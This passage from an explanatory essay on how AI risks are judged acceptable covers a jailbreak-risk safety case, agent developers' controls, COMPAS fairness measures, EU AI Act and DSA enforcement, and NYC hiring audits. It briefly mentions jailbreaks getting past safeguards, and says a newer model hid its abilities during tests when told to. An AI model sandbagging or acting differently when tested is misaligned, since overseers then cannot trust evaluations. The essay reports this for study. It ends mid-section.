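The next step is to estimate whether the extra work would deter people. The example considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose a novice needs 30 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success. If getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, reaching the same chance takes 90 days, and many novices would give up before then. Specialists estimate how long novices are likely to persist.

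The model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the harm that one success would cause. It then subtracts the expected harm without the assistant. In an invented example, people make 20 attempts a year, and each success would kill 1,000 people. The average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant, 1% with an unprotected assistant and 0.2% with a protected one. The expected deaths per year are then 20, 200 and 40, so the protected assistant adds 20.

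If T is 25, the developer may release the assistant. If the specialists had estimated 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the same assistant with the same safeguards would add 30 deaths and fail. Nobody has good statistics on how many novices attempt such attacks, so the outcome may depend on a figure that the red team can't measure.

#### After release

Clymer and colleagues have their developer keep reassessing the risk after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses and sharing what they find. The developer may release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. Its red team must keep working after release, including by searching online for new methods. If a forecast shows the risk rising above T, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

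They test the last rule by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards worthless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed T because novices still need time to carry out an attack, so a developer that reacts within one month is fast enough. But they call the choice of one month arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's settings. If an attack took only days, the developer would probably react too late, a problem they leave open.

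The approach also works only while the developer controls access, so it doesn't suit open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

#### How good is the argument?

Much of the safety case rests on what its authors call "expert assessment", even though it looks quantitative. Experts judge whether the requests are representative, whether the assistant could cause harm in any other way, and whether the model's inputs are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which would be false if people shared a jailbreak. They describe the result as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

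They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and they are probably right. A critic who expects 30 attempts a year can enter that number and see what changes, which isn't possible with a statement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. However, people may forget where the numbers came from. The Nimrod aircraft also had a detailed safety case, written by people who already believed the aircraft was safe.

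The argument that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use is now weaker. It relied partly on the observation that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a newer model can often hide its abilities when told to. That doesn't prove that models will deceive testers without being told to, but a developer writing this safety case now would need better evidence that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use.

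### What the developer still chooses

Even for a functional risk like this one, a developer that follows the whole procedure has to make at least four choices that the evidence can't determine.

Clymer and colleagues do not specify a value for the threshold T. They suggest that the developer set it by translating the verbal risk levels in its own safety framework into numbers. Two companies that both promise to avoid "severe" risk could therefore choose values of T that differ by a factor of ten.

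The developer also chooses the threat model, meaning who might attack and how. The example covers only novices using one route to harm. A trained biologist with a laboratory might need much less help and might pass the identity checks using their real identity. If the developer leaves such people out, the total risk may be far above T even if its estimate for novices is right.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how much testing was done. Ten contractors working for two weeks will usually find fewer weaknesses than a thousand people competing for a reward over six months. With the 3,000 blocked requests, less testing would have given the developer a worse bound, but when the measure is how long a red team takes to get through, a short search by weak attackers can make the safeguards look better. Readers therefore need to know how many hours the team spent and how skilled it was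 to interpret the outcome a developer publishes.

Finally, the developer decides when to stop testing. If the first 3,000 requests had produced six failures, it could have fixed those six, sent the same requests again and reported a clean result. That would mainly show that it had fixed the problems it already knew about. Clymer and colleagues limit this problem by not training the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through routine fixes that would also happen after release. Testers can use new requests each time, but someone still has to decide when enough rounds have passed without a serious failure, and a company with a launch date has a reason to decide this early.

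### Teams without a red team

Many companies that build products on other developers' models face the same problem with fewer resources. *The Perils of Agency* interviewed 35 developers at IBM who worked on different agentic products, and ten described trouble assessing risks. Some couldn't get enough realistic examples from clients to test on, and others doubted that standard benchmarks reflected how customers would use the product. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, which a team must be able to do to count failures.

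Thirteen developers said that mature controls for agents didn't exist yet. Seventeen worried that their existing controls were inconsistent, because many of these also run on language models. One such control is a second model that checks the first one's work, which one developer pointed out adds another point of failure. Another developer relied on a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution".

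Responsibility was also often unclear. Fifteen developers described having limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed to fall outside their own job. A team can test its own agent carefully and still depend on a tool whose weaknesses another team has no plans to fix.

These figures don't show how common the problems are across the industry. All the interviewees worked at IBM, and the researchers chose people who had already dealt with risks in their products. The counts include only people who mentioned a problem during an hour-long interview, so others may have had the same problem. IBM also had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, which many smaller companies lack.

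Some teams found workable answers. One developer set a high minimum score for an agent that handled IT tasks, reasoning that below 80% it would do the customer's system more harm than good. Anyone can check whether the agent meets that criterion, even though the team chose it. The same developer also tried to make the agent's actions reversible. This safeguard is easier to judge than a filter, because the team can test whether a deleted file can be restored without estimating how often the agent will delete the wrong one. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending confidential data to a stranger.

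## Why are ethical and societal harms harder to judge?

The IBM developer who wanted an IT agent to score at least 80% could check this by counting the tasks it completed. The developer of the hiring tool can count how many men and women it recommends, but people may still disagree about whether those numbers are evidence of harm. More data doesn't always settle such disagreements, as a dispute about a tool for American courts showed.

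### Two ways to be unfair

The program COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people in one Florida county who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for black and white defendants, because about the same share of each group with that rating went on to reoffend.

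In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found both patterns in the records of 6,150 defendants and proved that they were connected. A defendant who would not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk rating anyway, while a judge wants to know how far to trust the rating. A tool can treat two groups equally on one of these measures and unequally on the other.

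Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would reoffend. A tool flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, which is 400 people in A and 160 in B. In each group, 80% of the people it flags would reoffend, so it flags 500 people in A and 200 in B, including 100 wrongly in A and 40 in B. But A has only 500 people who would not reoffend, while B has 800. The false positive rate, the share of these people whom the tool flags, is therefore 20% in A and 5% in B.

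The developer could equalise the false positive rates with the same tool, but only by creating a different inequality:

| Version of the tool | Reoffenders found (A / B) | Flags that are right (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% |
| Ignores three in four of its flags in A, at random | 20% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 5% / 5% |
| Flags 120 more people in B who would not reoffend | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% |

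Ignoring flags in A means missing 300 more reoffenders. Adding flags in B harms 120 people only to make the groups equally badly off. A real developer would probably adjust the score at which the tool flags someone, with less drastic results, but could not make all three columns equal. Chouldechova's formula shows why:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that would reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, a difference in base rates makes their false positive rates differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

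Better engineering reduces errors but doesn't make the false positive rates equal. If the tool found 95% of reoffenders and 95% of its flags were correct, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, still a ratio of four to one.

In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, a tool that was equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Much of the gap ProPublica found could therefore arise without careless programming. But Northpointe's reply doesn't show that the tool was fair either. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and choosing which rate to equalise is a moral decision because it determines who suffers from the errors.

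The conflict can be milder in practice. In tests on 18 real datasets described in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), researchers found many models that were approximately fair by several measures at once. If the base rates in the example were 22% and 20%, the original tool's false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few people would object. According to *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), most methods for reducing bias enforce only one or two measures, so developers who use them may miss models that do reasonably well on all three. But someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and a small tolerance doesn't help when base rates are as far apart as 50% and 20%.

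Some remedies can also give two people with the same estimated risk different results because they belong to different groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to a 30% estimated risk raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's. US federal law has banned separate cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests since 1991.

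### When the numbers improve but the harm remains

Even people who agree on a definition of fairness need data to apply it. Court records include only the offences that the authorities found out about, so a group that the police watch more closely can appear to have a higher base rate. Hiring data are incomplete in a different way, because employers don't learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

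A developer can therefore improve a measure without reducing the harm. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The groups then appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies. In an audit study, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. A developer that relied on the usual measures to decide whether the mitigation was adequate would have accepted it.

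### Small harms that add up

Suppose a hiring tool gives men a 10% chance of an interview and equally qualified women an 8% chance. A woman who applies for 50 jobs can expect four interviews instead of five, and will probably blame bad luck. Across a million applications from women, the same difference means 20,000 fewer interviews.

A provider could describe the same product as low-risk or high-risk from the same data, depending on whether it counts harm per interaction or over a year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system can be tiny, while the chance that some interaction will cause harm during the year is high. Their example is social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects accumulate.

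Some effects also take years to appear. If fewer women get interviews for junior jobs now, fewer will have the experience to apply for senior jobs in ten years. By then employers will have changed their software and hiring policies several times, and nobody will be able to say how much of the shortage one tool caused. Gasiola and colleagues note that tracing these effects is expensive, especially for small companies. A provider that can't afford to trace them may be tempted to leave them out of its risk file.

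### The same error in another setting

How much harm a false positive does, if any, depends on how the tool's user acts on it. If a court uses the score to decide whom to detain, a false positive can put someone in jail. But Chouldechova notes that some services use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, so a high score may be a benefit. The people with reason to complain are then those the tool wrongly rates as low risk.

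*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests prioritizing different fairness measures for different uses. When a medical screening test leads only to further checks, it may matter most that the test misses the same share of sick people in each group. For detention, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor reading a clinical score needs a given score to mean the same level of risk for every patient.

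A provider that sells one scoring model to courts and to support services therefore can't choose a single fairness measure that is right for both. It may not even know how a customer uses the score. A valve manufacturer may also not know which tank its valve will protect, but the definition of a failed valve is the same in every plant.

### Who benefits and who gets a say?

Medical device makers may accept a residual risk because the benefit outweighs it, and usually the same patient bears the risk and receives the benefit. With many AI systems, some people benefit while others bear the risk. Prinzie, in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on the EU-funded standards site StandICT.eu, gives the example of a tool that decides who may enrol in an education programme. Wrongly rejecting a student may infringe their right to education, and the system's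 benefits typically can't make up for that. The college saves time and other students get quicker answers, but the rejected student does not benefit.

The provider's customer is the college, not the student. The college tests the tool against its own needs and can cancel the contract. The provider will hear quickly if the tool is slow or admits people who fail their exams, but probably won't hear if it rejects people who would have passed.

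People who might suffer from functional risks are often absent too. But a hospital that loses patient records to hackers knows it was attacked and can tell the authorities, whereas a rejected student or job applicant may not know that anything went wrong.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts the AI Act with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which an organisation must assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data. If the risk remains high after mitigation, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. It still makes the initial judgement, but it can't accept a high residual risk entirely on its own. Article 9 of the AI Act contains no similar duty.

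### Rights in a product standard

The AI Act protects fundamental rights through a kind of law that the EU had used mainly for physical products such as toys and lifts. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, has to turn those protections into instructions for engineers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which found that no other standards for this family of product laws have to cover fundamental rights in this way. The bodies that assess products have little experience with fundamental rights.

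The drafters began with Guide 51 and changed its definition of harm. In the text previewed by iTeh Standards, harm includes "interference" with a fundamental right as well as injury to health. An interference impairs the protection the right provides, whether or not it causes any detriment. For example, someone who reads your personal data without your consent interferes with your privacy even if nothing else happens. Secret surveillance is also an interference, even though the people being watched don't know about it.

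This solves one problem with the older vocabulary. Under the draft, a woman whom the hiring tool rejects because of her sex has suffered a harm even if she gets a better job the next day, so the provider can't dismiss the risk by showing that most rejected applicants find work elsewhere.

The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law permits some interference. Privacy is a qualified right, so a bank may check a customer's identity. The ban on torture is absolute, and it also forbids sending anyone to a country where they would face torture.

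Absolute rights are hard to fit into any scheme for accepting risk. Suppose a tool that helps officials assess asylum claims wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 well-founded claims as unfounded, and some of those applicants would face torture if sent home. Faster decisions can't justify sending anyone back to be tortured. But officials also make mistakes without the tool, so demanding zero risk would rule out every way of deciding claims. A provider can reasonably ask whether the tool reduces such errors and whether someone catches the rest.

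The draft keeps Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, which refers to the current values of society. That definition fits rights poorly, because rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority might be willing to treat badly. If most voters didn't mind a tool that mishandled asylum claims, the applicants would still have the same rights.

Annex C of the draft, which is behind a paywall, covers acceptance criteria for interference with rights. It takes up about five of the draft's 71 pages, including a part on how the protection of rights varies. The annex is "informative", so providers don't have to follow it.

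### Can product law protect a right?

Legal scholars disagree about whether this combination can work. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that it may fail if it doesn't account for structural differences between product safety law and the protection of rights. A post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, run by an association of constitutional lawyers, describes one such difference. Product rules set out in advance what a manufacturer must do, often with measurable physical limits, while courts work out the content of a right afterwards, as they hear arguments about particular people.

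Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, also argue that although the European Commission can reject a weak standard, it isn't a human rights body and has less incentive than the EU's Court of Justice to do so on behalf of fundamental rights. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a soft interior of technical standards. If the standards are weak, they expect other EU laws and institutions to provide the main protection for rights.

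In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor and volunteer member of the French standards commission on AI, makes the best case for addressing rights in AI standards. She accepts that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to decide what rights mean, but she doesn't think they need to decide that. She thinks engineers can learn from a standard which rights a system may affect and how to look for problems, while binding law still determines what is allowed. She also suspects that companies stress the standards committees' lack of expertise partly to avoid dealing with rights at all.

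This division of labour is sensible for finding risks, but it works less well when the provider has to declare the remaining risk acceptable, because courts will not have ruled on most new products by then.

### Probability times severity

Both the AI Act and the draft standard define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. When the harm is to a right, probability and severity are each hard to determine, and multiplying them is also difficult.

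A probability makes sense if everyone knows which event it refers to, but the provider can often choose the event. It can also benefit from collecting little data. Gasiola and colleagues describe a provider that does this, observes no violations and reports a probability of zero. They call such manoeuvres "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would help, since a provider would find it harder to make a harm look negligible by reporting "0.001% per interaction" if it also had to report the expected number of people harmed per year.

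The severity of ethical and societal harms has no natural unit. When preparing the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes award money for a violated right. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data outside the EU. But this was compensation for breaking the law. A company that multiplied €400 by its number of users and compared the total with its expected profit would be treating the right as something it could buy.

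People can still rank interferences with a right by severity. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) uses privacy as an example. Staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference, filming them there is more serious, filming them in their living room is worse, and filming them in the toilet is among the worst. Most people would agree with this order without being able to say how much worse each interference is than the one before. Malgieri and Santos want assessors to use more specific parameters than "gravity" and "magnitude", which they consider synonyms for severity.

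Turning such a ranking into a calculation can produce odd results. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, combine a questionnaire with a matrix of scores. Seven of the ten authors work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In a worked matrix for a loan tool, published by MediaLaws (2025), interference with human dignity scores 10 for intensity and 2 for the effort needed to remedy it. The average of the two, 6, is the severity, which the matrix multiplies by a probability level of 1. The freedom to conduct a business gets the same scores, so both rights end up with a score of 6.

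The matrix usefully makes assessors consider each right separately and write down their judgement. But a 6 for dignity and a 6 for business freedom do not measure the same thing. Averaging also lets an easy remedy offset a serious interference. A reader would learn more from the two original scores and the reasons for them than from the average.

Even where the units make sense, multiplying probability by severity can also give very different harms the same score. A 1 in 10 million chance of a harm rated at 1 million scores 0.1, and so does a 1 in 10 chance of a harm rated at 1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act doesn't treat such cases alike. It bans some uses, such as most live face recognition by police in public places, because they interfere so severely with rights, regardless of how probable the interference is. The researchers therefore read the Act as "severity-first",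 meaning that an assessor judges how serious the interference would be, and only then considers its probability and weighs it against other interests. This approach suits rights better than a single score does, but someone still has to do the weighing.

Providers have little practical help with that. Prinzie writes that many methods exist for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but that methods for rights are lacking, and asks readers to suggest some. The one person who replied to the post recommended openness and involving the people affected, and pointed to a draft about using AI to manage computer networks. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, found in interviews that many people working on high-risk AI don't know how to assess or mitigate risks to rights systematically. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions to help providers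 comply with the AI Act. One of them is "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?", which is the question providers themselves need answered.

### How courts weigh rights

European courts regularly judge interferences with qualified rights without numerical calculation. They use a proportionality test, which requires an interference to have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, and go no further than necessary. The aim must also be important enough to justify the interference.

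The last step requires judges to compare things that have no common unit, but their decisions follow a pattern. Malgieri and Santos cite a series of cases in which the EU's Court of Justice required a more important purpose to justify a more serious interference. The court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify laws making phone companies retain data about where their customers were and whom they contacted. In a later case, police investigating the theft of a phone wanted only the names and addresses linked to the SIM cards used in it. The court considered this a less serious interference, so investigating an ordinary crime could justify it.

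Proportionality could give providers a better test of adequacy than a risk score. The provider of the hiring tool would have to answer four questions:

- Is sorting applications faster a legitimate aim?
- Does the tool actually pick out people who can do the job?
- Is there a version that works as well and puts women at less of a disadvantage?
- Is the remaining disadvantage small enough for the tool's benefits to justify it?

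The middle two questions are largely factual, so an outside expert could check them. A tool that fails either one is inadequate, regardless of anyone's views on fairness. The argument about values comes last, when there is less left to disagree about.

This approach also clarifies Prinzie's point about benefits. A benefit to others can help justify a limited interference with a qualified right, but it doesn't cancel an interference that is already a violation. Some benefits also carry little weight. In a 2014 case about Google's search results, the Court of Justice held that the search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference with a person's privacy. A provider that defends a residual risk by pointing to its revenue would probably get a similar response.

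But a company applying the test to its own product lacks a court's safeguards. Judges hear from the person whose right is at stake, don't gain from the product's sale, and publish reasons that a higher court can review. A provider usually decides alone, before anyone has complained, and may not publish its reasons. Malgieri and Santos acknowledge that scholars dispute whether private organisations should balance rights. The test will improve a provider's reasoning only if the provider is willing to accept an unfavourable result, or if someone else can check that reasoning.

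### Functional thresholds contain values too

Societal harms, like functional risks, involve facts that can be measured. Audit studies measure discrimination by real employers, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

Functional thresholds don't come from measurement alone either. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds in place of explicit criteria for acceptable risk. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but someone had to decide that this ability was dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards and that a slightly weaker one wasn't. The strictness of a weapons filter also affects how its errors are divided between chemistry students, whose legitimate questions may be blocked, and possible victims of an attack.

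Value judgements affect more of the assessment when the harm is ethical or societal. Two people who disagree about how many weapons answers a filter may let through can still use the same test results, and both would prefer a filter that let through fewer without blocking more harmless questions. In the example with the two groups of defendants, people disagree about which column of the table to look at, and a change that closes the gap in one column opens a gap in another, so they can disagree about whether a new version is an improvement at all. This partly justifies the EU Code of Practice's decision to accept unmeasurable criteria for risks such as discrimination.

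Many decisions don't require settling that disagreement. A hiring tool that rejected every applicant over 50 would fail on almost any measure of fairness, so its developer could tell it wasn't ready to sell without choosing a measure.

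## What happened when organisations assessed societal harms themselves?

New York City's compulsory bias audit for hiring tools doesn't cover age, so it could miss a tool that rejected every applicant over 50. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

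### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the hiring tool that recommends 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is about 0.67. Auditors also calculate it for combined groups such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores instead of recommendations, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

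For a scoring tool, an impact ratio based on the median score can miss the harm completely. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if men have 80 of the 100 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 100 people, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

The ratio comes from the federal four-fifths rule of 1978, which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may then have to show that its selection procedure is related to the job. The agencies behind the rule did not intend 0.8 as a strict limit, and under their guidelines it also matters whether a difference is statistically and practically significant. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women get interviews, the ratio is 0.67, but one more interview for a woman would make the rates equal.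 If 30% of 50,000 men and 25% of 50,000 women get interviews, the ratio is 0.83, but women get 2,500 fewer interviews and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a background check clears 99% of white applicants and 96% of black applicants, the ratio of the black clearance rate to the white one is 0.97. But black applicants are four times as likely to fail, at 4% compared with 1%.

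Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no legal obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has therefore complied. Discrimination law still applies, though, and rejected candidates can use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit. Employers whose tools have the largest disparities therefore have the most reason to conclude that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them.

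*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also give auditors discretion over how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In some circumstances, an audit may also use data from other employers with the same tool. Suppose ten employers each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine of them interview 30% of each group, and the tenth interviews 30% of the men but 15% of the women. The tenth employer's own ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.5, but it could publish the ratio for all ten employers together, which is 0.95.

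In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software at their audit firm, Eticas, to run the city's tests. The difficulties they discuss include data reliability and which groups the tests cover. For example, if many candidates don't state their race, the ratio describes only those who do.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

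In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had published what the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, separately found 19 audits in the law's first six months.

Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. A recruiter might read only the 50 highest-ranked applications out of 5,000, and the employer could still reason that a person had made the decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null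 compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, considers itself exempt, or has no such tool.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with lower ratios may not have published their audits. Suppose 100 employers tested their tools privately, and the 30 with ratios below 0.8 decided that the law didn't cover them. The public would see only the 70 reassuring audits. Some of the 30 might instead have stopped using their tools, which would be a success for the law, but outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

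A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's consumer protection agency had found one. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

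The agency could have found more of these cases by checking more carefully, but better checks won't help much where the employer can argue that its tool is exempt. Complaints are a poor substitute, because candidates often don't know that software screened them.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. The term covers more in the DSA than in the AI Act. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being.

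Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigations, but the Act doesn't specify how much distress or election interference may remain.

Platforms published their first reports in late 2024. A typical report takes one risk at a time, explains how it could arise, describes the company's safeguards and rates the risk that remains. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups objected that the reports concentrated on what users post, neglected the design of the platforms and gave little data on whether safeguards worked. A reader might learn that a risk had fallen from "high" to "medium" but not how many people it still affected. More than a year later, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) still described methodological frameworks for assessing these risks as missing.

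#### Auditing without a benchmark

Under Article 37, each platform must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform must then correct the deficiencies and document how it did so (*Doing Audits Right?*, 2025).

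The method comes partly from financial auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) examined draft rules that asked auditors to consider three risks: that a platform would breach its obligations if it had no controls, that its controls would not catch the breach, and that the auditor would not catch it either. This scheme works in financial auditing because accounting standards define a correct figure, but no comparable standard exists for harm to civic debate.

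The Commission's final rules address this gap by requiring the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If a platform aims to review reported posts within 24 hours, an auditor can check whether it does. But the auditor has much less basis for judging whether 24 hours is too long for a post that encourages suicide.

### What the Commission decided

The Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by July 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The first was €120 million against X, over issues that included misleading verification badges and researchers' access to data. The other two were about risk assessment.

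In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess properly how often it exposed customers to illegal products. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site. When an independent testing organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission, a "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Temu had also not properly assessed whether its recommendations and payments to influencers made the problem worse.

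Temu disagreed with the decision, according to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). The Brussels Times reported in *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) that the Commission accepted Temu's plan in October. Under the plan, Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Temu's mitigation measures fell short.

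The European Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million in July for inadequate mitigation as well as inadequate assessment (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, AliExpress used a single quantitative indicator that did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing. It also overestimated how well its detection system worked and did not account realistically for its moderators' workload. Some sellers avoided the checks by listing products in the wrong category, and illegal products could stay online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate.

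In both cases the Commission could show that the company's assessment was wrong without deciding how many dangerous toys would be tolerable. Product law already defines which toys are illegal, and anyone can order a toy and test it. The risks in these cases were closer to functional risks than most of the harms in Article 34 are.

The Commission's cases about more disputed harms are still preliminary. In February 2026 it objected to features of TikTok that may keep people watching on "autopilot", such as the endless feed. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In November the Commission added that TikTok had inadequately assessed and mitigated "rabbit holes", in which the app keeps recommending similar videos about subjects like sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, *Can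 the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026).

Failure is harder to define here than with a toy. Twenty videos about grief might comfort a teenager whose father has died but worsen another teenager's depression. TikTok can count how often its feed repeats a subject, but someone has to decide when repetition becomes harmful. If the Commission issues a final decision, it will have to explain how much of this harm a diligent company should have measured.

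On 3 December the European Commission also announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that Meta had identified but that remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. Reuters had reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. If the report is right, Meta's acceptance criterion allowed an advertiser it considered 90% likely to be a fraudster to keep its account.

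### How OpenAI defined a good answer

No law specified how ChatGPT should reply to someone considering suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and published its methods and results later that month.

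OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, passed some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

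OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing desired and undesired answers. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or giving advice. This is much more expertise than most product teams consult. But OpenAI chose the clinicians and the areas and made the final decisions. In its account, it doesn't mention consulting people who had turned to ChatGPT in a crisis.

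OpenAI reported these results:

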